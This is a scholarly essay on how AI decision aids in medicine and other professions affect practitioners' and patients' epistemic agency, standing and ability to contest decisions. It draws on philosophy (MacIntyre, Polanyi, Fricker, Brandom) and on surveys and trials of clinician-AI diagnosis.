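# Human epistemic agency and contestability in AI-assisted professional judgment

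## Professional judgment with an AI system in the room

Doctors, nurses, caseworkers, judges and teachers increasingly make judgments with an AI system's output in front of them. In AI-assisted judgment, that output helps form a judgment for which a person remains responsible. Epistemic agency and contestability are recurring ideas in writing on the subject. Epistemic agency is the ability to form, test and revise one's own beliefs and to take part in inquiry with others. A decision or system is contestable when people can challenge it on relevant grounds and have it changed if they are right. Few institutions abolish either one outright. They usually allow professionals, at least formally, to disagree with the system, and they often allow the people judged to appeal, so much of the debate concerns how effective those permissions are in practice.

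In an invented but ordinary case, a doctor on a general medical ward opens the record of a 79-year-old woman who is four days into treatment for pneumonia. It is late on a Friday morning, and the patient's temperature and oxygen level have been normal since yesterday. A panel at the top of the screen reads "suitable for discharge today" and gives her risk of readmission within 30 days as 6%. The doctor doubts the recommendation because the patient got out of her chair more slowly than yesterday, asked the same question twice, and lives alone. Hospital policy lets the doctor override the recommendation if she types a reason into a box, but she can accept it with one click and without giving a reason.

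The override is a formal right, a permission or entitlement written in a law, contract or policy. Whether the doctor can use it depends on her effective capacity, meaning the knowledge, time, authority and freedom from penalty needed to exercise a formal right. She needs to know, for example, whether the 6% already accounts for the patient's walking and empty flat. If it does, the number already reflects her worry. If it doesn't, she has information the system lacks and a good reason to depart from it. She also has eleven more patients to see. A bed manager may be able to reverse her decision an hour later, and the hospital may keep a monthly count of each doctor's overrides. The feedback is also lopsided, because if she keeps the patient in and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the extra night prevented a fall or wasted a bed.

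Under that same policy, a doctor in one hospital could override the system in a minute while a doctor in another almost never would. Mussie (2026) describes how this can happen in *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis of clinical decision support in African health systems. Practitioners defer to a recommendation because it seems objective or because the institution endorses it, even though they have reasons to question it, and human oversight stays "formally intact while becoming substantively weakened". The argument is conceptual, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

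Five parties have a stake in what the doctor types. The doctor is the professional responsible for the decision. The medical student beside her is the trainee, who will make such decisions alone in a few years. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The hospital is the employing institution, which bought the system, wrote the override policy and needs the bed. The developer, who has probably never seen the ward, chose the training data and the outcome to predict.

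### Shared standards and tacit knowledge

A doctor's doubt deserves more weight than a passer-by's because the doctor belongs to a professional practice. A professional practice is a shared activity, such as medicine or social work, whose members learn, apply and revise common standards of good judgment. The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). Kazakov (2021), in *Exclusion and Legitimacy*, lists internal goods, standards of excellence and a history as the components of MacIntyre's account.

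Internal goods are those a person can get only by doing the activity itself. MacIntyre's example is a child whom an adult rewards with candy for playing chess. As long as the child wants only the candy, it has every reason to cheat. Once the child cares about the analysis and imagination that chess calls for, cheating defeats only the child. In medicine, diagnosing a patient correctly would be an internal good, while a salary or an available bed would be an external one.

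The standards have to come from somewhere other than the learner. On MacIntyre's account, anyone who enters a practice accepts the authority of its standards and the inadequacy of their own performance when judged by them. A student who misses a heart murmur can't reply that she listens for different things. Once she is competent, she may well argue that a standard is mistaken, and MacIntyre allows for this, since practitioners have revised their standards throughout the history of every practice. He also distinguishes a practice, such as medicine, from the institution that houses it, such as a hospital, which has to manage money and beds. So when a hospital installs a discharge tool, it is an open question whether the tool reflects the doctors' standard of a safe discharge or the hospital's need to move patients on.

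Much of what a practitioner learns this way is never put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to the philosophy of science, began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". According to the essay *tacit knowledge* (2020), Polanyi immediately conceded that it is hard to say exactly what this means, but there are clear and familiar examples, such as recognising a face without being able to list the features that identify it. In *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*, Jha applies the idea to medicine. The clinician integrates many clues into a single diagnosis through a process that is never fully conscious. A teacher can point out the clues, but the pupil has to integrate them. The article *Polanyi's tacit knowing and the relevance of epistemology to clinical medicine* (2010) goes further, claiming that most clinicians hold a simple picture of medical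 knowledge that doesn't match how they practise.

This makes the box on the ward doctor's screen awkward to use. She has to enter a reason in words, but she is going on a sense that the patient looks wrong. "Slower out of chair, repeated a question" captures little of what she noticed, and a bed manager may not see it as a reason. Tacit judgment can also be mistaken. A sense that something is off may come from twenty years of treating pneumonia or from a bad night's sleep, and a doctor's prejudice against a patient can feel to her like insight. A hospital therefore has a fair motive for wanting reasons in writing, but this policy is lopsided because it requires them only from the doctor who disagrees.

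### What appears on the screen and what stays hidden

The 6% in the example is a *risk score*, an estimate of the chance of some event, which software computes from the patient's record. If the model is well calibrated, about six in every hundred patients with that score will be readmitted within 30 days. Caseworkers see similar scores for the risk of harm to a child, and judges for the risk of reoffending. Doctors have long used scores, and Mussie grants that worries about standardised judgment are decades older than today's AI. But a doctor can work out CURB-65, a common score for the severity of pneumonia, in her head: one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. With a machine-learning model, she sees the total and perhaps a few contributing factors. She doesn't see which patients supplied the training data, how the model handles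 a missing entry, or how much worse it performs on people unlike those in the data. The predicted event may also be unclear. "Readmission" could mean to any hospital or only to this one, and a patient who dies at home never counts as readmitted.

In an *image reading*, the software marks a region of a scan or attaches a label such as "no fracture detected". The radiologist can check the mark against the scan, which gives her more evidence than a percentage alone. She can't see what in the image produced the mark, or whose readings served as the ground truth, the labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a system. An unmarked scan is riskier to rely on, because there may be no abnormality or there may be one of a kind that nobody trained the system to detect.

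An *alert* is usually a risk score with a cut-off. Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital sets the system to raise an alert when the estimate exceeds 10%, the decision threshold. The nurse gets a warning about a patient at 11% but not about one at 9%, though the two hardly differ. Whoever chose 10% weighed missed cases against false alarms, but the screen shows neither that tradeoff nor the patients just below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of those patients but cause more interruptions. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt et al., 2025), a review of 58 articles, reports a fear that physicians will develop "alert fatigue" and grow numb to the notifications.

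An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and writes a *drafted note* for the doctor to correct. She sees fluent text, but she doesn't see what the software left out unless she goes back over the conversation. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, stress that a scribe selects and rearranges information, that it may drop the nuance of a patient's story, and that it can attribute words to the wrong speaker. Because the doctor was present, she can compare the draft with her memory, which she can't do with a risk score. The next doctor to read the note can't make that comparison, because she wasn't there. Ursin and Salloch also report a disagreement about what the doctor gives up when she becomes an editor. Some hold that writing the note is part of working out what is wrong with the patient, at least in complex cases. Others reply that a doctor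 who types less has more attention left for listening and for the diagnosis.

The newest form is the *conversational answer*. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, takes a question in ordinary language and returns a summary of published research with links to the studies and guidelines. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* describes a doctor who used it to check whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a drug. The links make the answer look easy to check, and some doctors follow them before they act. But the links lead only to studies the system included, so doctors can't tell from them what the search missed or whether the summary overstates a small trial, which Mint lists as a known error.

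OpenEvidence is free to clinicians and funded by advertising. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that the company expects 400 to 500 million dollars in advertising revenue this year, and adds that nobody claims the advertisements determine the treatments. The company's legal notice, quoted in Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), disclaims any intention to replace professional judgment. The notice formally leaves that judgment with the doctor, as the override box does on the ward.

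### How many clinicians use these tools

The best recent figure for the United States comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February of that year. Of the physicians who answered the question, 72% said they used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI applications their practice offered.) The physicians reported their own use, and the list of applications had grown since the earlier rounds, so the exact rate of increase means little. The breakdown by task is more informative. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, followed by 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and only 17% for help with diagnosis. These figures may well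 miss some older forms of AI, because a doctor who reads a risk score in the record every morning may not think of it as AI.

The share is lower worldwide. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, 49% of whom used AI tools for work. Only 37% considered such tools trustworthy, and 19% did in the United States. Many clinicians evidently use tools they don't fully trust, which may be sensible if they check the output.

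Usage logs avoid the problem of self-report. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied some 950,000 American clinicians on OpenEvidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), the number active in a month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries, 51.9%, concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that the company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors. It also reports that residents and fellows, who are still in training, sent 27.2% of physicians' queries, and that about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. Doctors therefore often consult the system where they are least equipped to catch its mistakes, which matters for effective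 capacity. The logs don't show whether an answer changed what anyone did.

### Refusing, challenging, teaching and setting standards

One worry about this kind of reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. The ward doctor would show this bias if she noticed the repeated question, could not explain it, and still sent the patient home because the panel recommended discharge.

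Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. In their review, Schuitmaker and colleagues compare it to the case of pilots who rely on the autopilot and are unprepared when a crisis comes. When a trainee never acquires the skill, writers call this never-skilling.

People on the ward may need to do more than the override box allows. It lets the doctor *refuse* the recommendation and keep the patient in for another night. The patient's daughter *challenges* the decision when she points out that the record still lists a carer who stopped coming in the spring, and asks the staff to correct it and decide again. She needs someone who has to answer her and has the power to change the outcome. The people who hear her objection must also give it weight, which philosophers discuss as epistemic standing.

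The doctor *teaches* when she has the student examine the patient before either of them opens the panel, and then asks what he noticed. Doctors seem to worry more about trainees' skills than about their own. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned about skill loss among students and residents, and 28% about skill loss in themselves. People *set standards* when, for example, the ward's doctors and some former patients get the hospital to judge discharges by falls at home as well as by readmissions. Most physicians want some part in decisions about AI, though usually a modest one. In the same survey, 55% wanted a say in the adoption of AI tools and a further 30% wanted responsibility for it.

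A ward can lose one of these capacities and keep the rest. A consultant with thirty years' experience may override the panel every day but teach her students little by doing so, because they see only the click. A patient may win an appeal in a hospital where no junior doctor dares to type an objection in the box. Or suppose a doctor has enough time and freedom to refuse a recommendation, but the hospital and the developer still judge discharges by readmissions alone. She keeps in a patient who might have fallen at home, and the patient isn't readmitted within 30 days, as the model predicted. The audit then records a correct recommendation and an unnecessary night in a bed, so her refusal counts as a mistake even though she was free to make it.

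In the longer term, the capacities depend on one another. If the student never learns to see what was wrong with how the patient got out of her chair, he will have the same right to override the system but will seldom find a reason to use it.

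## What epistemic agency and epistemic standing are

To disagree with the discharge panel, the ward doctor needs epistemic agency to work out for herself what she thinks about the patient. She also needs epistemic standing, which means that the bed manager and her colleagues treat her doubt as something they have to answer. She can't supply this standing herself, because it consists in how other people treat her.

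### Controlling one's beliefs and taking part in inquiry

Some accounts define epistemic agency by control over belief. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, asks how much control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs, and borrows an example from Patrick Bondy. Claire grew up among racists and came to believe that white people like her are superior. She later learns that science doesn't support this belief and wants to give it up. AI could make this harder. A political manipulator could use it to target her with propaganda. Her social media feed could leave out people who disagree with her, without anyone intending it. Or she could keep seeing statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, and mistake the correlation for causation. She would still be free to change her mind, but keeping the belief would take less effort than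 revising it.

The point about statistics is the easiest to apply to the ward. The doctor can believe the 6% on the screen without effort, but to doubt it she has to examine the patient again, phone the daughter and find out what the model left out. This is only an analogy, since Coeckelbergh writes about social media and measures none of these effects. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe a fuller surrender of control called "belief offloading", in which people let an AI system form and uphold their beliefs, and this affects how they act and what else they believe.

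Other accounts define epistemic agency by what people do in an inquiry. Bortolotti (2025), in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, defines it as the capacity to pursue epistemic goals, including acquiring, producing, sharing and using knowledge. *Beyond Tools* (Chen, 2025), a study of AI in schools, uses the term both for teachers' control over how they form and revise knowledge and for everything they do to reach an epistemic goal, such as choosing a simulation for a lesson on the phases of the moon or judging what the pupils understood. Chen also points out that people delegate such work all the time. Hardly anyone forecasts the weather for themselves, for example, and people don't lose agency by relying on a forecast if they have some sense of when to rely on it.

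The choice between these accounts matters for someone who thinks freely but has no part in shared inquiry. Suppose the ward doctor can revise her opinion of any patient, but nobody tells her about the meeting where the hospital decides what the discharge tool should predict. She has lost a good deal of agency if agency includes taking part in inquiry, but none if it is only control over belief. A doctor who sits on every committee and repeats whatever the panel recommended does take part, but the beliefs he contributes are hardly his own. Epistemic agency therefore needs both control over one's beliefs and a part in shared inquiry. Control has to include the ability to test beliefs, because a doctor who can't examine the patient or find out what went into the score can change her mind about the score but can't check whether she should.

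### Being believed, taking part and getting an answer

The best-known account of lost standing is Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker suffers *testimonial injustice* when a hearer gives her less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. In Fricker's example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, and the fiancé's father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition and facts. She is right, and he discounts what she says because she is a woman. An honest mistake about someone's reliability doesn't count, since Fricker requires a prejudice that resists contrary evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, this is a wrong as well as an error because being a giver of knowledge is essential to human value, so the hearer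 harms the speaker even if the misjudgment has no further consequences.

Credibility is only part of standing. Christopher Hookway observed in 2010 that a person can be trusted as an informant and still be shut out of the discussion. In his example, a student asks a question to contribute to a debate, but the teacher treats it as a request for information. (In Bortolotti's retelling, the student raises an objection.) The teacher may trust everything the student tells him and still not see her as someone who could change the direction of the argument. Philosophers call this kind of exclusion *participatory injustice*.

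Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) helps explain what such a person lacks. For Brandom, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to it, allows others to repeat it on her authority, and takes on a duty to justify it if someone properly challenges it. She doesn't have to answer every "why?", because many claims count as justified until somebody has a reason to doubt them, and the doubter may have to defend the doubt. On this view, a person has standing on a question when others are obliged to answer her relevant objections or withdraw their claim, and they do so. They can answer an objection by explaining why they reject it.

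The 6% on the screen looks like an assertion, and a doctor may repeat it to the patient's family as if someone were prepared to justify it, but software can't have a duty to justify anything. Unless someone at the hospital or the developer takes on that duty, the ward doctor has nobody to direct an objection to.

Standing also varies with the question and the audience. A patient usually has more standing to say how her pain feels than which antibiotic to use. Because standing is a matter of how others actually treat a person, someone can have more of it than they deserve, as a loud consultant may when colleagues respond respectfully to a weak objection.

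A hearer can give someone standing without believing everything they say. Bortolotti asks only that the hearer engage with what the speaker says before discounting it, at least when the speaker is an authority on the matter, as people usually are on their own feelings. She discusses a recorded assessment at a British emergency mental health service. A young man she calls Robert said he felt miserable and suicidal. The practitioner replied that he sometimes smiled, and later suggested that he wouldn't end his life because he had events to go to that evening. Robert left with advice to try a self-help website and continue his university counselling. The practitioner had asked for his account, then disputed it before finding out what he meant. Bortolotti says that such examples don't show how common the problem is.

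### A nurse who needs agreement and an expert who gets no reply

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward thinks a patient in pain needs a higher dose, within the prescribed range. Hospital policy lets her give it only if the recommendation on her screen matches her judgment. She can still form an opinion, test it by examining the patient, and revise it, but the policy takes away her *autonomy*, in the sense of being able to act on her own judgment.

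Whether she has also lost standing depends on what happens when she and the system disagree. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a controlled drug before it is given, and few nurses take that as an insult. If the second nurse refuses, the first can ask why, and either can call a doctor. The nurse with the dosing system is in much the same position if a doctor must promptly consider her disagreement. If no one has to consider it, her judgment counts only when she agrees with the system.

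Suppose a hospital pharmacist with twenty years' experience can override any alert about a drug interaction. Each time, she types out why the alert is wrong. The software files her comment, and nobody at the hospital or the developer ever replies. She has the autonomy that the nurse lacks, but little standing with the people who run the system. The developer may even retrain the model on her overrides, which makes her a trusted informant with no part in the discussion, much like Hookway's student. Bortolotti cites a description by the philosopher José Medina that fits her case: others let a person speak but withhold proper uptake, so that her words have no effect. Medina developed the idea for members of marginalised groups, but the same mechanism affects a senior pharmacist even if she does not belong to one.

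The pharmacist still has her *expertise*, her *job security* and her skills, so losing standing is different from losing any of these. A first-year student has little expertise, but he has standing if the consultant takes his question seriously and answers it. A surgeon who no longer operates by hand may have suffered *deskilling* even though everyone still listens closely to her opinion. But one loss can lead to another. After a few years without a reply, the pharmacist may stop looking closely at the alerts.

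### Can workers keep their jobs and lose their standing?

Malone, Afroogh and colleagues (2024), in *When Trust is Zero Sum*, argue that debates about automation worry too much about job losses and overlook what may happen to the people who stay. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Being trusted on matters within one's expertise is an important good for a worker. Her dignity depends on it, and so does her influence.
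2. When two recommendations conflict, whoever follows one rejects the other. Trust is therefore often *rivalrous*, as a loaf of bread is: what one party gets, another goes without.
3. An employer may keep its staff, add an AI system, and require the staff to consult it, defer to it or agree with it before they act.
4. The staff then have a smaller share of trust than before, and their employer no longer treats them as experts whose judgment is good enough by itself.

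A policy that saves every job can still leave workers with what the paper calls an epistemic harm. The harm becomes an injustice if it results from prejudice, for instance if doctors keep their discretion while nurses, who are more often women, must agree with a machine.

It is hard to deny that trust is a good for workers, although they might reasonably prefer to be trusted less and make fewer mistakes. The claim that trust is rivalrous, so that one party gains it at another's expense, is more doubtful. Malone and colleagues define trust as a disposition to credit others with competence and truthfulness, which promotes reliance on them. In their examples, however, it is adopting a recommendation that is exclusive, not trust. A patient whose surgeons disagree about an operation can follow only one surgeon's advice, but she can think just as highly of the other. She may even trust her doctor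 more because the doctor uses a good tool.

They partly concede this, writing that trust is "not *always* rivalrous", since people sometimes trust several advisers on the same decision or combine conflicting advice into one plan. On the ward, the staff could keep the patient until the evening and have a physiotherapist watch her walk. The argument can still hold, because it requires rivalry only in some workplaces, but it needs evidence about which ones. Rivalry is most likely where the choice is yes or no, the same two advisers disagree repeatedly, and a rule decides in advance whose advice to follow. Under such a rule, one adviser is chosen over the other every day, and colleagues may well learn to stop asking the nurse.

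Malone and colleagues also give no figures for how often employers impose such rules. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, physicians used AI much more often to summarize research than to help with diagnosis. A summary doesn't usually compete with the doctor's verdict, so the argument applies to only part of what clinicians do with AI. The claim about gender is also partly conjecture. Malone and colleagues suggest that patients might rank an AI system below male doctors but above female ones, so that it would displace only the women. They cite studies in which patients rated female doctors less favourably than male ones, but those ratings don't show where patients would rank an AI system.

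The most serious objection is to the last step. If the system judges doses better than the nurse, she may deserve less trust on doses, in which case an employer who trusts her less on them takes away nothing she was owed. Malone and colleagues assume a worker who is "sufficiently trustworthy", and grant that the loss of honour "may or may not be warranted". But being good enough by oneself doesn't entitle anyone to the final say when something better is available, just as few people would say that being careful entitles a surgeon to skip a checklist.

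The argument survives in a narrower form. The weight that the nurse's verdict receives should depend on how reliable she is, compared with the alternatives. Whether her objection gets an answer is a separate matter, because a less reliable judge can still know something that the system doesn't, such as that the patient vomited up the last tablet. Workers can therefore lose standing without losing their jobs, and they are wronged when a relevant objection goes unheard, whether or not they are the better judges overall. (When a professional should defer to a more accurate system is a further question, which turns on epistemic authority.)

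### Adversarial collaboration

Malone and colleagues' remedy is to stop building systems that do the same task as the professional. They call their alternative *adversarial collaboration*, a term they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wanted scientists with opposing hypotheses to design an experiment together instead of attacking each other's results in turn. In the AI version, the human makes a recommendation and the system scrutinises the grounds for it. The system might bring up counterevidence, offer another explanation of the facts, or make the best case for the opposite view. The human responds, perhaps over several rounds, and makes the final decision.

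On the ward, the screen would show no green panel. The doctor would write that she wants to keep the patient in because the patient seems slow and confused. The screen might then show that the patient had a sleeping tablet at midnight, which would explain both symptoms. The doctor could check this and decide whether to change her mind. Because the software gives no verdict of its own, nobody has to choose between the software and the doctor.

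Malone and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary collaboration may be better than their design when the stakes are high, as in deciding whether a tumour is cancerous, because getting the right answer may then matter more than the worker's standing. They see a stronger case for their design when the stakes are low (as when a radio DJ chooses dance music), when the human knows things the system can't, or when the workers have little status. A nurse's work often combines high stakes, private knowledge of the patient and low status, and the paper gives no rule for weighing these factors. It also reports no trial of the design, so it is unknown whether doctors would take the criticism seriously or dismiss it like any other alert.

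Adversarial collaboration requires the professional to answer the system's objections but doesn't require anyone to answer hers, and better software can't close that gap. The pharmacist could spend all day replying to well-made counterarguments while her own complaints about the software went unread. The design also can't protect her standing if the institution undermines it. A hospital could, for example, turn the system's criticism back into a verdict by requiring a manager's signature whenever the system raises more than two objections.

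### If the system never made a mistake

Much of the case for keeping people able to object rests on the fact that AI systems make mistakes. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, asks what would remain of that case if they didn't. In Yao's thought experiment, people give a system a goal, constraints and a role, and it carries out the task flawlessly. It gets no facts wrong, shows no bias, protects privacy, and can explain how its output follows from the goal. But Yao stipulates that it has no authority to decide which purposes should count, whose interests matter, how much dependence on it is acceptable, or who must answer for the result.

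Even then, Yao argues, there can be *capacity dissolution*, in which people and institutions gradually lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair the outputs they rely on, even as those outputs keep coming and may improve. For example, a hospital may get more complete discharge summaries while its clinicians become unable to reconstruct why a patient went home. Unlike deskilling, this can happen while specialists keep their skills and a formal route of appeal exists. Everyone involved assumes that somebody else still understands the work, and the patient sees only the finished decision.

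Yao names five capacities that people need for delegated work to remain answerable. They overlap with the four capacities a ward needs (to refuse, challenge, teach and set standards), but Yao groups them differently.

| Capacity in Yao's account | What people with it can do | Nearest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| End-setting | State, question and revise the goals a system serves | Setting standards |
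| Reason-giving | Connect an output to reasons that others can inspect and test | None; all four use it |
| Contestability | Question assumptions, data and burdens, and get a remedy | Challenging |
| Refusal/revision | Say no, leave a workflow and rebuild it | Refusing, and partly setting standards |
| Participation | Learn and renew standards by practising with others | Teaching, and partly setting standards |

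Reason-giving has no single counterpart, since the doctor gives reasons when she overrides the panel, the daughter needs them to challenge the discharge, and a student learns by hearing them. Tacit knowledge also complicates it, because a doctor may be right to refuse before she can say why. Yao pairs refusal with revision because a refusal achieves little if nothing can be done afterwards. On a ward, though, different people are often responsible for each, since the doctor on duty can refuse at eleven o'clock but rebuilding the workflow takes a committee. Setting standards covers more than end-setting, because after a hospital has agreed on its goal, someone still has to choose the decision threshold and the labels that count as ground truth. Teaching has no row of its own in Yao's scheme because the whole account is about learning, which is how people come to have all five.

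The thought experiment gives little independent support for the claim that people must still be able to set purposes, because that follows almost directly from Yao's stipulation that the system lacks authority over them. It is more useful for separating objections about facts from objections about goals. When the patient's daughter points out the outdated entry about the carer, she is correcting a fact, and a flawless system would have left her nothing to correct. If she objects that the hospital should also count falls at home, she is disputing the goal, and her objection would stand even if the system predicted readmission perfectly.

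One could object that a hospital needs only a few people who can argue about goals. Yao agrees that nobody has to understand everything, and that losing some practices, or having tasks become obsolete in general, does no harm. The concern becomes urgent when a system is part of a consequential practice, the institution treats the system's output as evidence of human judgment, and the people affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or have something changed. A signed discharge summary meets all three conditions. The paper is a conceptual analysis, and Yao doesn't claim to have measured capacity dissolution anywhere.

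### Patients and the opioid risk score

Patients can lose standing to a system as well. The main example in the literature is NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Giorgia Pozzi applied Fricker's ideas to it in 2023, and *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) develops the argument. Clinicians and pharmacists see the score in the patient's record. The company hasn't fully disclosed how it calculates the score, but critics report that the score draws on factors including a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. People in rural areas travel far for ordinary reasons. In one study the paper cites, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had been diagnosed with cancer.

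Better data would fix some of this, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that it wouldn't fix everything, because clinicians come to use the score to decide whether to believe the patient. If a patient says her high score is wrong, clinicians may discount her protest because the score marks her as a high-risk patient asking for opioids. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe a woman with endometriosis whom a hospital discharged because of a high score, without giving her a chance to explain. It later turned out that her record included medication for her pet, a mistake that only she was likely to spot.

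The clinicians' standing suffers too. A doctor may formally prescribe against the score, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report that doing so exposes her to legal liability and that she could lose her licence. They also cite research in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying drug-monitoring profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. This shows that the profiles affect treatment, but not why the clinicians disbelieved these patients or whether they were usually wrong to do so.

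Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that anyone who alleges epistemic injustice in health AI must give evidence that it is occurring and then show that it makes the system undesirable on balance. Fricker's account requires prejudice, and a doctor who ignores a patient because of automation bias may be making a serious mistake without being prejudiced against the kind of person the patient is. Low credibility is also sometimes deserved. Airline passengers care a great deal about a safe flight, but nobody wrongs them by ignoring their views on how to fly the plane. If a validated score predicted addiction better than patients and clinicians could, discounting their opinion on that question might reflect the evidence. Other things that matter in care, such as preventing harm, might also outweigh a real epistemic injustice.

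Hummel accepts that NarxCare is a case of epistemic injustice. The score lacks adequate validation, and in one study, patients wrongly flagged by one of its components were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Clinicians' judgment therefore loses out to the score even though they know something relevant that it omits. But his reasoning rests on accuracy, and he doesn't show that anyone acted from prejudice. He allows for structural accounts of epistemic injustice that don't rely on individual prejudice. On those accounts, his point about automation bias is less damaging than it seems, since an institution that rewards clinicians for following a score could wrong patients without anyone disliking them.

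His challenge succeeds against careless use of the label. It has less force against the complaint that patients lose standing, because that complaint doesn't depend on the doctor's motives. The woman with endometriosis had a relevant objection, and nobody had to answer it, whatever anyone thought of her. A more accurate score wouldn't have changed that. A score can be right about most patients and still count a dog's prescription as one patient's own, and a high risk of addiction doesn't determine how much pain a person is in or what to do about it. Hummel makes a related distinction between deciding what the medical problem is and using a tool to solve it. Patients may have little to add to the calculation of a risk score, but a great deal to say about whether avoiding opioids should be the aim.

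Hummel is right that researchers know very little about how common any of this is. He also sees that demanding evidence can be unfair to the people it concerns. Patients with fibromyalgia have pain that standard tests don't detect, so a hospital that accepts only test results as evidence will never learn that it ignores these patients. This is a reason to look for different evidence. For instance, researchers could have actors present the same history and the same correction to clinicians, and show a high score to half of the clinicians and no score to the rest. They could then count how many in each group checked the record before deciding.

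## When a professional should defer to a more accurate system

A professional's objection can deserve an answer even when she should defer to a more accurate system. Suppose a system and a doctor each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients, and the system diagnoses 90 correctly and the doctor 80. Whose answer the hospital follows matters only when the two disagree, so the system's lead of ten comes entirely from those patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 26 patients, and the system is right on 18 of them and the doctor on 8. A doctor who always insists on her own answer misdiagnoses ten more patients than she would by following the system, and some of those patients come to harm.

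Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, note that little research exists on patients harmed because a clinician overruled a correct AI system. Their own example comes from an amusement park, where in 2015 someone overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured.

The doctor can reply that she doesn't need to be better than the system overall. If she could tell which 8 of the 26 disputed patients she was right about, she could override the system for those 8 and follow it for the rest, and together they would get 98 patients right. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, her overrides do more good than harm as long as she is right in more than half of them. The argument for deference therefore depends on how well professionals choose which cases to override.

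### Doctors alone, systems alone and the two together

The best-known trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, the language model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The physicians had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose one and propose next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

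GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, but in only three runs. The researchers had carefully refined its prompt, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians used such models less than once a month, if at all. Clinicians had also written up the cases beforehand, so the model never had to take a history from a patient. Assistance did better in a related trial of 92 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, where those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about what to do next.

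Later diagnostic trials also found a benefit. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the same cases to 70 physicians with a customised GPT-4, which made its own diagnosis and then compared it in writing with the physician's. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. The AI group first answered alone and then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5. The researchers counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

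| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (average score) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (correct answers) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85% when they saw the system's output first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that may be due to chance. The paper reports two scores for the model alone, 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results, and neither differs significantly from the assisted physicians' scores. In the kidney trial, the clinicians without AI apparently had no reference sources, which probably makes the AI's benefit look larger than it would be in practice.

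In the kidney trial, clinicians also lost more accuracy by keeping their own wrong diagnoses than by accepting wrong suggestions. In 178 answers, the clinician began with a wrong diagnosis and GPT-5 suggested the right one. The clinicians corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right to begin with, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But GPT-5 was usually right, so few of those 69 can have come with wrong suggestions. Experiments that deliberately give wrong advice are a better test of that danger.

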